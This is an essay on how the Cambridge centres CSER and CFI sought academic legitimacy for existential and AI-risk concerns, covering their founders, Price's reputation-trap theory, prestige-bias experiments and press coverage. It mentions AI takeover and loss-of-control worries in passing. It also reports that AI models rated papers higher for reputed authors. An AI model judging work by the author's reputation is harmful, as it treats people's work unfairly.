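# Did a Cambridge Home Give Academic Legitimacy to Existential-Risk and AI-Risk Concerns?

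## The Cambridge centres and the claim made for them

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a research centre at the University of Cambridge whose staff study threats to human survival, including engineered viruses, nuclear war, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence. The philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn proposed it in 2012. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which grew out of CSER and deals only with AI, opened in 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. The founders wanted both to get research done and to make the subject respectable, and two of them have since said that the Cambridge name helped.

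### The founders

Price and Tallinn met in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011, when they shared a taxi to a conference dinner. Price was about to leave Sydney for Cambridge to take up the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy. Tallinn, one of the engineers who had built Skype, told Price that he thought himself as likely to die from an AI accident as from cancer or heart disease. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for the *New York Times*, Price (2013) recalled that he had heard the argument before but had never met anyone who found it so pressing, let alone someone from the software business. When he wrote the essay, Price was still less pessimistic than Tallinn, but he had come to think that nobody had good grounds for confidence that things would go well.

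Tallinn had come to the subject from outside the universities. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, in 2007 he came across an online essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, and spent most of a year reading everything else Yudkowsky had written. He then gave $5,000 to the Singularity Institute, the small Californian nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked.

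Rees was very much an insider. He was Astronomer Royal, a former president of the Royal Society and a former master of Trinity College, and he had published a book on threats to civilisation in 2003. Price introduced the two men and described himself as a catalyst. In an account of its tenth-anniversary panel, CSER (2021) reported Tallinn's recollection that the three men had different visions: a centre close to the British government, a centre that would raise the topic's impact in the world, and a centre for deep academic research.

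### From announcement to working centres

The University of Cambridge announced a proposal for a centre on "extinction-level" risks from technology in November 2012. For more than two years the project had little money or staff time. *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) summarises an account from the man running CSER day to day. Tallinn had given £60,000 to start it (Popular Science later gave a higher figure, close to $200,000). A large bid to the European Research Council had narrowly failed. All three founders had other full-time jobs, and Ó hÉigeartaigh was only then moving from 30% to 80% of his time on the project.

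There were workshops and, in February 2014, a joint public lecture by Price, Rees and Tallinn, *Existential Risk*. But when Hebden (2015) described the centre in *Playing with Technological Dominoes* in April 2015, it was still a network of people with no physical home, and its first three postdoctoral researchers were due that summer. The centre then grew quickly, from one researcher in September 2015 to eight by August 2016, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh (2016) in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update*.

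CSER had almost no research staff before the middle of 2015, so any effect it had on its subject's reputation until then came from its name, its list of advisers and some events. Those years are therefore a fairly clean case of borrowed prestige, meaning credence or attention that a claim gets from the person or institution attached to it. CSER's own scholarship could only have had an effect later.

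CFI had an easier start. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) announced ten years of funding and about ten new postdoctoral posts across Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Price was to direct the centre, with the machine-learning professor Zoubin Ghahramani as deputy. CSER had developed the proposal, but its own interest in AI was in catastrophe and superintelligence, whereas CFI would also study nearer-term issues such as autonomous weapons, and opportunities as well as dangers. Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped that a decade of secure funding would allow talented people to expect lasting careers in the field. The centre opened on 19 October 2016, and Stephen Hawking spoke at the launch.

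### Respectability as a declared aim

Nobody has to read the search for legitimacy into the founders' motives afterwards. In the 2012 announcement Price conceded that some of the ideas sounded like science fiction, and then treated this as a reason for the centre to exist. If the risks were real, it was an additional danger that they should stay outside serious investigation for what he called "sociological reasons". What better place than Cambridge, he asked, to give them "the prominence and academic respectability that they deserve"? (Price later worked the thought up into a theory of "reputation traps", subjects that scholars avoid because taking them seriously costs them standing.)

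The same aim appears more bluntly in later documents. A University of Cambridge fundraising page, *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*, gives CSER's goal as steering a small fraction of Cambridge's intellectual resources, and of its reputation, to the task. Price told Hebden that the founders had deliberately picked extremely well-respected advisers "to counter any perception of flakiness". In 2016 Ó hÉigeartaigh still listed raising the "reputability" of the subject among CSER's early aims.

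Price and Tallinn also reported success. Price said that by 2015 AI risk had become much more of a mainstream topic than two years before, and "that's partly thanks to CSER". In 2011, Tallinn had named reputation, funding and talent as the field's three problems. At the anniversary panel, he said its reputation had greatly improved, partly because a centre had both "Cambridge University" and "existential risk" in its title. Both men sensibly gave the centre only part of the credit, but they were judging their own project, and neither offered a way to check its effect.

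### What the words mean, and whose respect is in question

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Ó hÉigeartaigh gave nearly the same definition in an interview with the journalist Richard Sergay, using the example of a nuclear war that people survive but after which they struggle to rebuild civilisation. Price's 2013 definition was narrower and covered only catastrophes that are "our fault", meaning those arising from human technology. The term "global catastrophic risk" is looser and means a risk of death or serious harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity survives.

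The AI risk that worried Tallinn is that advanced AI could cause extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Many researchers use the phrase much more broadly. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published risk classifications, uses a definition that covers any "unfortunate occurrence" associated with developing or deploying AI, including a biased loan decision or a lost job. These are real harms, but academics can be entirely comfortable with research on them and still be uncomfortable with talk of extinction. A rise in research on "AI risk" in this broad sense is therefore poor evidence that they have come to accept Tallinn's concern.

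A subject has academic legitimacy when scholars can work on it, publish on it and be hired for it without damaging their reputations. Legitimacy does not make the subject's claims true, since people have built good careers on theories that turned out to be false.

A subject can also have the respect of journalists but not scholars, or the reverse. Scholars show respect through what they publish, cite and hire for, and journalists through whom they quote and how seriously they treat the subject. Lalitha Sundaram, one of CSER's earliest postdocs, recalled at the anniversary panel that in her first week *Wired* ran pieces about supermen saving the world and a top ten of risks. She worried that people would dismiss the centre as doom-mongering or a vanity project. Press attention of that kind may well lower a subject's standing among academics.

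The university is a third audience, and permission to use its name is a weak sign of its respect. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Hebden that people wrongly imagine a university automatically funds a centre once famous people are attached to it. The university's own funding, lasting posts and degrees would be better evidence of its buy-in.

### The claim in five premises

Spelled out, the case for the Cambridge centres runs like this:

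1. Before 2012, AI risk lacked academic standing.
2. Afterwards, it gained standing.
3. The Cambridge home was a cause of the gain.
4. AI risk itself gained, and not only catastrophic risk in general.
5. The gain outweighed its cost.

The premises need different evidence, and someone could grant that Cambridge made AI risk respectable and still think the price too high.

### The subject's standing before 2012

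If AI risk lacked academic standing, one would expect most discussion of it to take place outside universities and experts to ignore or dismiss it. Ordinary academic work on the subject, paid for by ordinary funders, would be evidence that it had standing. The record from around 2010 contains some of both.

The central idea dates from 1965, when I. J. Good, a Cambridge-trained mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, and so set off an "intelligence explosion". For decades academics mostly did not pursue the idea. It was discussed instead in internet forums, popular books and the workshops of the Singularity Institute. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues at the institute, sets out their case.

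In 2008 the president of the AAAI, AI researchers' main professional association, convened a panel of leading computer scientists on the long-term future of the field, as its chairs explained in Horvitz and Selman (2009), *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion. In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman summarised the general view that the field's progress deserved careful study but no urgent action, and that the warnings, which came from outside AI, seemed too alarmist.

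This is good evidence that the worry had low standing among the people best placed to judge it, but weaker evidence that it was taboo. The panellists met, considered the worry and disagreed with it, which is how a discipline ought to treat a claim it finds unconvincing. A thin literature can mean that scholars are afraid to touch a subject, or that they have looked at it and think it premature.

Catastrophic risk in general was taken more seriously, at least when the right person raised it. Rees's 2003 book, *Our Final Century*, gave civilisation no better than even odds of lasting until 2100 and included superintelligent computers among the new hazards. Reviewers argued with the book but did not ridicule it. In *End of the world?*, for Issues in Science and Technology, the physicist Robert Park put the threat from runaway nanomachines at zero but still called the essays brilliant. The Independent's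 reviewer, in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, thought the fifty-fifty figure "pretty much guesswork" but added that this was no comfort. AI, however, was a small part of Rees's case. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, Rees (2003) presented the book's argument to a university readership and discussed engineered viruses and lone fanatics, but not AI.

An account that starts in 2012 leaves out earlier work at Oxford, where the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had been running since 2005. Beckstead's notes list a short piece in *Nature* in 2005, an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophic risks and an accompanying conference in 2008, and a paper in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2010. By 2014 the institute had twelve staff and a budget of about £700,000 a year, more than 80% of it from industry and academic funders. Philosophers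 elsewhere had also begun to take an interest. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers replied to 26 contributions to a journal symposium on his article about the intelligence explosion.

So only a weaker form of the first premise holds. AI risk had little standing among AI researchers and was marginal in most universities, but it already had a base at one of the most famous of them, along with some respectable publishers and a few well-known philosophers. Cambridge could only add to the standing it already had.

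### What would settle the rest

The easiest premise to test should be that AI risk gained standing after 2012. Supporting evidence would include papers on loss of control in ordinary journals, advertised posts, surveys in which AI researchers call the problem worth studying, and newspapers no longer illustrating the subject with pictures of the Terminator. The premise would be weaker if the numbers stayed flat, or rose only for bias, jobs and other harms outside the narrow sense of AI risk.

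It is much harder to show that Cambridge caused any of this, because there were other possible causes in the same years. Selman reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their attitude about five years after the panel, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. FHI is another possible cause. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who then worked for both institutes, listed creating legitimacy for existential risk among FHI's achievements, and counted the founding of the Cambridge centre as one of the results. (Beckstead was an FHI employee and warned readers of his bias.) Even Price's conversion in the taxi fits the Cambridge story poorly, since he was impressed by Tallinn's standing in the software industry.

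The premise would be stronger if outsiders reported that the Cambridge name had made them willing to listen, or if experiments showed that readers judge the same claim differently when it carries a famous university's name. It would be weaker if attitudes changed just as much among people who had never heard of CSER, or if the timing of those changes matched technical progress rather than the centre's activities. Oxford, where FHI closed in 2024, allows a comparison.

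Both centres were broad by design, so a gain in legitimacy for existential risk in general was not necessarily a gain for AI risk. Hebden attributed CSER's early spread into synthetic biology, climate change and geoengineering to Rees's influence. Tallinn defended the spread on tactical grounds, telling Popular Science that the other subjects were "really just gateway drugs": people would come for climate change and stay for superintelligence. If that prediction is right, some of the scholars and officials who arrived through climate or biology should later have taken up AI risk, and more often than similar people with no tie to the centre. If they stayed with their own subjects, the respect that CSER won for work on catastrophic risk in general may have done little for AI risk, the cause that brought Tallinn to Cambridge.

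In 2016 Ó hÉigeartaigh listed seven researchers by topic, besides Price and himself, and one of them was working on AI. Research on AI risk lost out from the other six appointments only if the money and the people could have gone to it instead, and some of the funders might never have paid for a centre devoted to superintelligence alone.

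## How a respected university might make an idea respectable: theory and experiments

If Cambridge changed the standing of AI risk, its reputation must somehow have passed to the idea. Price has a theory of how that can happen, which he developed from the case of cold fusion. In 1989, two chemists in Utah claimed to have produced nuclear fusion in a tabletop apparatus. Price collected his essays on the subject in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price, 2022).

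### The reputation trap

Most laboratories that tried to repeat the Utah result failed, and within about a year cold fusion had become a byword for bad science. Price argues that physicists then risked looking like cranks if they showed interest in new positive results, so few examined them. The subject's reputation stayed bad because nobody whom other scientists trusted assessed the new results, and the people already working on it had lost the standing they needed to persuade others. Price thinks the reasoning is circular. Scientists ignore new evidence because they consider the subject pseudoscience, and they consider it pseudoscience because the first replications failed.

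Avoiding a subject can also make the research on it worse. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) quotes the Caltech physicist David Goodstein, who wrote in 1994 that cold-fusion papers hardly ever reached refereed journals and so escaped normal criticism. Cold-fusion researchers felt besieged and were reluctant to criticise one another for fear of arming their enemies. "In these circumstances, crackpots flourish," Goodstein wrote. After a few years of this, the field partly deserves its bad reputation, and outsiders find it harder to tell whether the original claim was any good.

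Usually the delay does limited harm. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who discovered that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, faced ridicule before they won a Nobel Prize, and patients presumably waited longer for good treatment. Price worries about warnings of catastrophe, where a delay could be fatal. He borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's point that how much error people should tolerate depends on how much harm the error would do. An emergency room tests many healthy people to miss as few heart attacks as possible, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to convict few innocent ones.

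Investigating a warning is worthwhile whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that the warning is right, *L* is the loss that a timely investigation would then avert, and *c* is the cost of the investigation. If an inquiry costs £1 million and could avert a loss of £10 billion, any chance above one in 10,000 justifies it. Scholars who ask only whether a claim is probable will dismiss many warnings that are worth investigating.

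The rule lets in too many ideas. Anyone can raise *L* by imagining a worse disaster, and no university has the staff to investigate them all. Price was not sure that science could avoid harmful traps without "opening the floodgates". CSER conceded in its application to the Templeton World Charity Foundation that far more fringe ideas have failed than triumphed. In 2015 the foundation funded a project that included work on reputation in science.

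In spring 2012 Price remarked to Rees that some of the topics they had in mind for CSER had a reputation for being "a bit flakey", and Rees answered that this was why the project mattered. They decided that the centre could act as a "reputational counterweight". Cambridge's name and the centre's distinguished supporters would offset the stigma, so that researchers could investigate neglected risks and find out which needed attention and which they could safely leave alone.

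### Is cold fusion a fair comparison?

Scholars are often right to shun a subject. Few people would call it a pathology that zoologists do not apply for grants to find Bigfoot. *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a sceptical Why Evolution Is True blog post about one of Price's essays, mentions Bigfoot and alien abductions alongside cold fusion.

Price accepts that reputation is indispensable to quality control and that the traps usually do useful work. He has to show that cold fusion is an exception, and his record there is poor. He bet several critics, at long odds, that within three years at least one of two inventors would produce fairly convincing evidence of a working device. In 2019 the three physicists who judged the bets found against him on both inventors. (Some of his critics came from the Silicon Valley rationalist community, where Yudkowsky's arguments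 about AI had found many of their first readers. People who held one disreputable view evidently had no trouble shunning another.)

Price replies that the judges were more open than some of his opponents to the weaker claim that the field deserved serious attention. That may be so, and a person can lose such a bet and still be right to want more research. But a centre that uses its reputation to make shunned subjects respectable has to choose which ones to support, and Price's optimism about cold fusion is some evidence that choosing well is hard.

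From the mid-2010s, Google spent about $10 million on cold-fusion research at several universities and laboratories, and in 2019 the researchers reported in *Nature* that they had found no sign of the effect claimed in Utah. Yet the field's standing rose. *Calling Attention to Elephants* (Price, 2024) describes the scientific results as mainly negative and the reputational ones as "immediate and strongly positive". The European Union gave nearly €10 million to two research teams, both of which cited Google's interest, and a US energy agency later awarded $10 million. The chief scientist of a US Navy laboratory said that the *Nature* paper had spurred his group's work.

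If Price is right about the causes, a respected name improved the standing of a shunned field while the evidence for the field's main claim got no better, which supports his theory.

The episode gives less support to the idea that a professor's or university's name is enough to make a subject respectable. Price held one of the most famous chairs in philosophy when he began defending research on cold fusion, yet in 2017 a physicist on the selection committee kept his essay out of an anthology of Australian science writing. Goodstein described how Francesco Scaramuzzi, a respected Italian physicist, presented new positive results at the University of Rome in 1993. The senior professors listened politely, and if they took anything away, it was regret that so fine a scientist was still obsessed. Cold fusion hurt Scaramuzzi's reputation, and his reputation did not make the subject respectable.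 Google, by contrast, had brought money, laboratories and a paper in *Nature* along with its name.

AI risk was probably never in as deep a reputation trap as cold fusion. Physicists had tried to replicate the Utah experiment and mostly failed, but nobody in 2012 could run an experiment on a superintelligent machine. The AI researchers who dismissed the worry were therefore relying on their judgement of where their field was going. They were still willing to discuss it, as the AAAI panel had been. Price recalls only mild stigma at Cambridge. When he arranged an invitation for Tallinn to give a public lecture there in February 2012, some staff at the host centre worried that the topic was too "way out" for their distinguished-lecture series.

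Price's broader premise, that science is conservative, also needs some care. *Is novel research worth doing?*, a study of peer review at 49 journals, reports no strong link between a paper's novelty and its reviewers' recommendations. But a reputation trap would stop scholars from writing the papers at all, so its effect would not appear in the journals' records.

### Credibility from the software industry

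Tallinn has described his own part in similar terms. In a 2018 interview, he said his programming career had given him a "brand" as a side effect. He looked for bugs in an argument, as he would in a program, and if he found none, he gave the argument some probability. He then attached his reputation to arguments he believed but that people would not take seriously without a brand. Some of them came from what he called "a bunch of weird people at the Singularity Institute".

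His example of a success was Price. Tallinn remembered the 2013 *New York Times* essay as saying that Price began to take familiar arguments seriously because somebody with a reputation for practical work in software did. Price remembered it a little differently, writing in 2024 that he had been interested in the ideas themselves and impressed by Tallinn's evident commitment to acting on them. On either account, Cambridge was drawing on Tallinn's credibility at this stage.

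Tallinn therefore took the argument from Yudkowsky's essays and passed it to Price before Cambridge could lend its name to anybody else. Rees, who had written about such dangers for years, needed less persuading. Without the Cambridge centres, Tallinn would still have had his reputation, and he could have lent it to another university or to none. By 2018 he had supported between ten and twenty organisations and projects in the field. Cambridge could add a different kind of credibility, which might persuade people who are not much impressed by a software fortune.

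In 2018 Tallinn reported mixed progress. The range of acceptable public discussion "now firmly includes at least some version of AI safety", he said, and people could raise it without becoming outcasts. But in a "respectable" setting, by which he meant one where people care mostly about looking respectable, the weirdest thing anyone could mention was still technological unemployment. This was six years after the founders proposed CSER and two years after CFI opened. By his estimate, it was still unacceptable to talk about losing control of AI among the very people the founders had hoped to win over. He was trying to widen what people could discuss by presenting AI as an environmental risk, arguing that a machine would have no reason to preserve the narrow range of conditions in which humans can live.

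By 2023, governments in Washington and London were discussing extinction from AI. Looking back, Price thought the causes of this would be difficult to disentangle, and wrote that the work in Cambridge "may have played some part, especially in the early stages".

### What sociologists would expect

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that when a famous scientist and an obscure one make comparable contributions, the famous one gets more of the recognition. He called this the "Matthew effect", after the verse in Matthew's gospel that says those who have will be given more. The advantage can grow, because recognition brings money and an audience for the next piece of work. If Merton was right, a warning about AI from Rees would attract more notice than the same warning from Yudkowsky, who had been giving it for years.

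Merton's effect concerns individual scientists. In a 2005 article, Scott Frickel and Neil Gross asked how whole schools of thought, which they called scientific and intellectual movements, gain ground despite resistance from other scholars. They argued that such a movement is more likely to arise when high-status scholars are unhappy with the direction of their field. It is more likely to succeed if it can offer jobs, money, an institutional base, and places for recruits to meet, such as conferences and departments. Its members must also present their ideas in a way that fits what their colleagues already care about.

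The Cambridge centres fit much of this description. They offered posts and workshops. CSER's Templeton application used the phrase "extreme technological risk", which must have been easier for a biologist or a funder to accept than "superintelligence". The centres fit least well on status. High-status dissenters help a movement largely because colleagues in their own field respect them, and neither a cosmologist nor a philosopher of science had much standing among machine-learning researchers. This suggests that the Cambridge names had more influence on philosophers, officials and journalists than on the people building AI.

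### Experiments on names and judgement

Controlled experiments show that a name can change an expert's verdict, sometimes greatly. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a real finance paper by two researchers at Chapman University: Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper, showing each one Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. The team had kept the paper off the internet so that reviewers could not look up its authors.

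The name affected who was willing to read the paper at all. Among the people who answered the invitation, 38.5% agreed to review when it named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. To separate this from any effect on judgement, the team sent some invitations without a name and revealed the author only on the manuscript. That part of the experiment produced 313 reports:

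| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.3% | 24.8% | 9.9% |
| None | 48.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 22.5% | 18.6% | 58.8% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also judged the paper's contents more favourably, including whether the data supported the conclusions. They could hardly have been trying to win favour, since the authors never learned the reviewers' identities. But the experiment used only one paper in one discipline, and because Smith and Inoua worked at the same university, it tested the effect of personal fame. It is therefore relevant to what Rees's or Hawking's name could do for an idea, but doesn't show what Cambridge's could do.

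Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, tested the effect of institutions' names at a computer-science conference on web search and data mining. They split the reviewers at random into two groups, one of which could see authors' names and affiliations. Each paper went to two reviewers from each group. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, by 1.58 for papers from a top university and by 2.10 for papers from a top company. At this computing conference, then, a top company's name helped a paper more than a top university's did. A paper with an even chance of a positive review would rise to about 61% with a top university's name on it, and to about 68% with a top company's.

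Reviewers at this conference bid for the papers they want to review, and those who could see the authors' names bid for 22% fewer papers and leaned towards famous institutions. This slightly complicates the result, because the two groups differed in how they came to review a paper as well as in what they knew about it. *The role of author identities in peer review* mentions that other researchers have raised concerns about the design and methods.

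Earlier evidence on universities is also mixed. In the late 1980s the economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers submitted to the *American Economic Review* to review with or without the authors' names. According to Tomkins and colleagues' summary, authors at top institutions did about equally well either way, while those at middling institutions did better when reviewers could see who they were.

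A much larger recent study, *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found a small effect in more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewing there is officially anonymous, but many authors post their papers online first, so the study compared papers whose authors a reviewer could have looked up with those whose authors a reviewer could not. Ratings rose with the prestige of the authors' institutions in both groups, perhaps because well-placed researchers write better papers on average, but they rose slightly faster when the names were discoverable. Between the least and most prestigious institutions, the extra advantage was 0.06 to 0.19 points on a 0-to-10 scale, depending on which of three methods the team used to score papers with several authors. With one of those methods, it was not statistically significant. Reputation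 mattered most for borderline papers and did not get clear rejects accepted.

These numbers are much smaller than those in the Nobel experiment, but Huber and colleagues showed their reviewers a laureate's name, while ICLR reviewers would have had to search for the authors' names, and many presumably did not. Zhao and colleagues also gave 600 of the papers to five AI models, along with invented descriptions of the authors. Four of the five models rated the same paper 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when its author was described as highly reputed rather than little known.

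The reviewers in these experiments each had to reach a verdict on individual papers, whereas a scholar who hears that Cambridge has a centre for existential risk can ignore the news. None of the experimenters put a famous name on work that the reviewers thought disreputable. In that case the author's standing might fall instead, as Scaramuzzi's did in Rome. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* reports that controlled experiments on prestige are few, often limited to one journal or conference, and sometimes contradictory.

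The experiments also measure how favourably people judge work, not how accurately. There was no independent measure of the quality of Smith and Inoua's paper, so we cannot tell whether the reviewers who saw Smith's name were too kind or the others were too harsh.

### Does prestige buy only a hearing?

Critics of borrowed prestige can cite these findings. If a laureate's name cuts the rejection rate from 65% to 23%, a weak claim with a prestigious name on it may escape criticism it deserves. Readers can reasonably take a university's name as a sign that competent people have checked a claim, but little such checking had taken place in CSER's first years, before its researchers arrived.

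Prestige can affect how an idea is judged as well as whether it gets a hearing. The reviewers in the table had all agreed to read the paper before they saw any name on it, yet their verdicts were very different for Smith and Inoua. The natural defence, that prestige only gets an idea a hearing, fits Price's original plan. He wanted cold fusion to clear a low bar for attention, and he later criticised *Nature* for refusing AI risk the same treatment. The experiments partly support this defence. Smith's name made people readier to read the paper, papers from famous institutions attracted more bids from reviewers, and reputation barely helped the worst submissions to ICLR.

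When a respected name wins a claim more belief than it deserves, the harm depends on how soon the claim can be tested. In 2011 a team of physicists in Italy reported neutrinos that travelled faster than light. A physicist friend of Price's thought the report less improbable than an Italian engineer's claim to have a cold-fusion reactor, because respectable scientists had done the work. The report was wrong, but physicists could inspect the apparatus and repeat the measurement, and within months the error was traced to a loose optical lead. In 2012 the argument about superintelligence concerned machines that did not exist, so any credibility it gained from Cambridge could have lasted for years before anyone could test it.

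## Evidence from press coverage

Unlike the reviewers in those experiments, the journalists who reported the plan for CSER in November 2012 had no research to judge, because the centre had not produced any yet. They had an announcement, a website and some founders who were willing to talk. Their articles are therefore a good place to see what effect Cambridge's name alone could have on the legitimacy of AI risk.

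### The "Terminator centre"

The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* carried a picture of the Terminator, the killer robot from the films. The article ended with a joke ("Survival of the human race permitting, the centre will launch next year"), but the middle was serious. The reporter relayed the founders' view that the subject needed mature attention, and quoted Price's hope of pushing it forward "in the respectable scientific community". According to the BBC, the centre would study biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology and climate change. Although this list did not name AI, the headline, the picture and nearly all of the text were about it.

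Other outlets also used "Terminator" in their headlines. Fox News carried a story from the Sun, *'Terminator center' to open at Cambridge University*. SiliconANGLE published *Center For Study Of Existential Risk To Assess "Terminator" Threat* (2012), and Giant Freakin Robot published *Cambridge University To Establish A Center For Terminator Studies*.

Often the joke went little further than the headline. Millman's trade press article, *Cambridge University boffins to combat rise of the machines*, quoted Price's explanation at length that gorillas are dying out because humans control their environment, not because humans are hostile to them. The Fox News text quoted Rees, without mockery, on people who worry too much about train crashes and too little about improbable disasters with global consequences.

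Anders Sandberg, a researcher at FHI, collected such headlines in an Oxford Uehiro Centre blog post, *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*. He calls the habit of dismissing a message for its surface features, without thinking about it, the silliness heuristic. People may find a claim silly because it sounds absurd, because it would make no difference to them if true, because taking it seriously would make them look foolish, or because their community finds it unacceptable. Fear of looking foolish also keeps scholars away from the subjects in Price's reputation traps.

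Sandberg thought that most people put the danger from machine intelligence in the same class as the danger from summoning demons, and so never learned that experts disagreed about it. A picture of a red-eyed robot can also make an argument about machines that are merely indifferent to us seem silly, however clearly the researchers explain the difference.

He gives an unflattering account of how the press produces the effect. Journalists want a striking contrast, and "staid old Cambridge looking at wild future threats is a good story". They illustrate it with an image that everybody knows, then copy one another, each version a little further from the original. Later reporters get their idea of the subject from these copies.

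Sandberg had a professional interest in the matter, and he offered headlines and an argument but did not test what readers came away believing. Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* defends the film comparison, arguing that Skynet, the military computer system in the films, is a decent introduction to the problem, even though the androids are not.

He advised researchers to lead people slowly from one sensible proposition to the next until they accepted a conclusion they would once have laughed at. He warned that this could take a lifetime. Tallinn's "gateway drugs" plan relies on much the same kind of gradual persuasion.

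A local newspaper column shows how the plan could fail. In *Robot uprising to be studied*, Hill worked from the BBC's report and its list of four dangers. He found three of them "perfectly reasonable" but called the fourth, which he took to be robots, "batshit crazy", because the AI he knew best, in video games, was easy to outwit. Neither Cambridge's name nor the more respectable subjects on the list made AI risk more credible to him, and the robots did not make the other subjects less credible. He was one columnist writing for laughs, but his distinction would leave catastrophic risk in general with more standing and AI risk with none.

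### What the Cambridge name did for the story

The Cambridge name very probably helped the project get press coverage at all. Plans for a university centre with hardly any money do not usually make international news, and editors repeatedly put "Cambridge" in their headlines. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) introduced the project with "believe it or not", then noted that it had a respectable list of advisers, "not to mention the Cambridge name".

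The press had reasons besides Cambridge to cover the centre. The Fox News story introduced it through "astronomer royal Lord Rees" and recalled his warning, made long before the centre existed, that humanity could wipe itself out by 2100. Tallinn's connection with Skype probably drew coverage too. The number of articles exaggerates the interest, because a handful of editors chose the story and the others followed them. The Next Web and Hill both relied on the BBC, and Fox News relied on the Sun.

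The Cambridge name did much less for how journalists framed the story, and it may have done some harm. If Sandberg is right about contrast, a more dignified university makes worries about robots seem funnier. Grist wrote that scholars at "fancypants British university Cambridge" thought robots might try to wipe us out. The Hooded Utilitarian's *The Terminator Time Travels to Cambridge University to Study Nietzsche* is an open letter to CSER from an English professor who studies superheroes. He was delighted to have found people "willing to look sillier than me", though he conceded that Cambridge dwarfed his own small college and that the founders' degrees and publications put him to shame.

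Neither writer doubted Cambridge's prestige, but it did not win them over, just as Scaramuzzi's had not won over the professors in Rome. The founders did get space to explain themselves. Price's argument about indifferent machines reached a very large audience more or less intact, beneath a picture of the Terminator. He had wanted a hearing for neglected risks and he got one, although it is hard to know how many readers stopped at the picture.

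The name could also have helped in a third way, by making CSER's researchers regular sources for journalists writing about AI. The 2012 stories cannot show this, because any reporter covering a new centre will quote its founders. Calls from reporters working on stories that weren't about the centre would be much better evidence.

### From 2014 to 2026

The tone was different after CSER's first public lecture in February 2014. In *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind*, a long feature for the South China Morning Post, Whitehead granted in one sentence that the scenarios might sound like Hollywood plots, then moved on to the founders' case that they deserved serious study. She wrote that the quality of CSER's advisers was "testament to how seriously the issue is being taken".

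The founders' choice of eminent advisers had the intended effect on Whitehead, at least. But her reasoning is a little circular, because the advisers had agreed to lend their names and she then treated those names as evidence that the scientific world was concerned. The four she mentioned were a cosmologist, an economist, a zoologist and a geneticist, none of whom could speak for AI researchers. She also credited Rees's 2003 book with getting many people to think about existential risk, so she did not believe that interest in the subject began with the centre.

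Stephen Hawking, the cosmologist on her list, spoke at the opening of CFI in October 2016. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* gives the full text. Hawking argued that there is no deep difference between what a brain and a computer can achieve, so computers can in theory match human intelligence and then exceed it. He said the benefits might include an end to disease and poverty. The dangers he named included autonomous weapons, new ways for the few to oppress the many, economic disruption, and an AI with "a will of its own" that conflicted with ours. He said the rise of powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that "we do not yet know which".

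Journalists picked up Hawking's line that AI could be the best or worst thing to happen to humanity, which the University of Cambridge (2016) had published in a notice the day before. Business Insider's *Stephen Hawking hailed a new AI research centre* mentioned the centre in its headline and described its work on the ethics and governance of AI. Other coverage focused more on Hawking himself. ShortList's *Stephen Hawking believes A.I. could be the worst thing to happen* left "the best" out of its headline and told readers to run for the hills, but also said that when Hawking talks about technology, "you listen". The International Business Times' *Will Robots Take Over* placed the speech in a series of warnings from Hawking and Elon Musk.

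This coverage was more deferential than that of 2012, but mostly towards Hawking. He had been warning about AI since 2014 and could get into the newspapers without a centre's help. In the speech, he recalled that he and a few others had called for more research at that time, and said he was "very glad that someone was listening to me!" In this case, the new centre gained prestige from a physicist who had no special expertise in AI.

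By 2023, ties to a famous university could count against AI-risk concerns. That July, after ChatGPT had made AI a daily news story, the Washington Post published Nitasha Tiku's *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). Tiku reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation built on a Facebook fortune, had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing a talent pool to work against rogue AI. The money included more than $1.5 million for an existential-risk initiative at Stanford and fellowships that paid student leaders up to $80,000 a year. She wrote that colleges gave the movement "a pathway to prestige" and a place to recruit.

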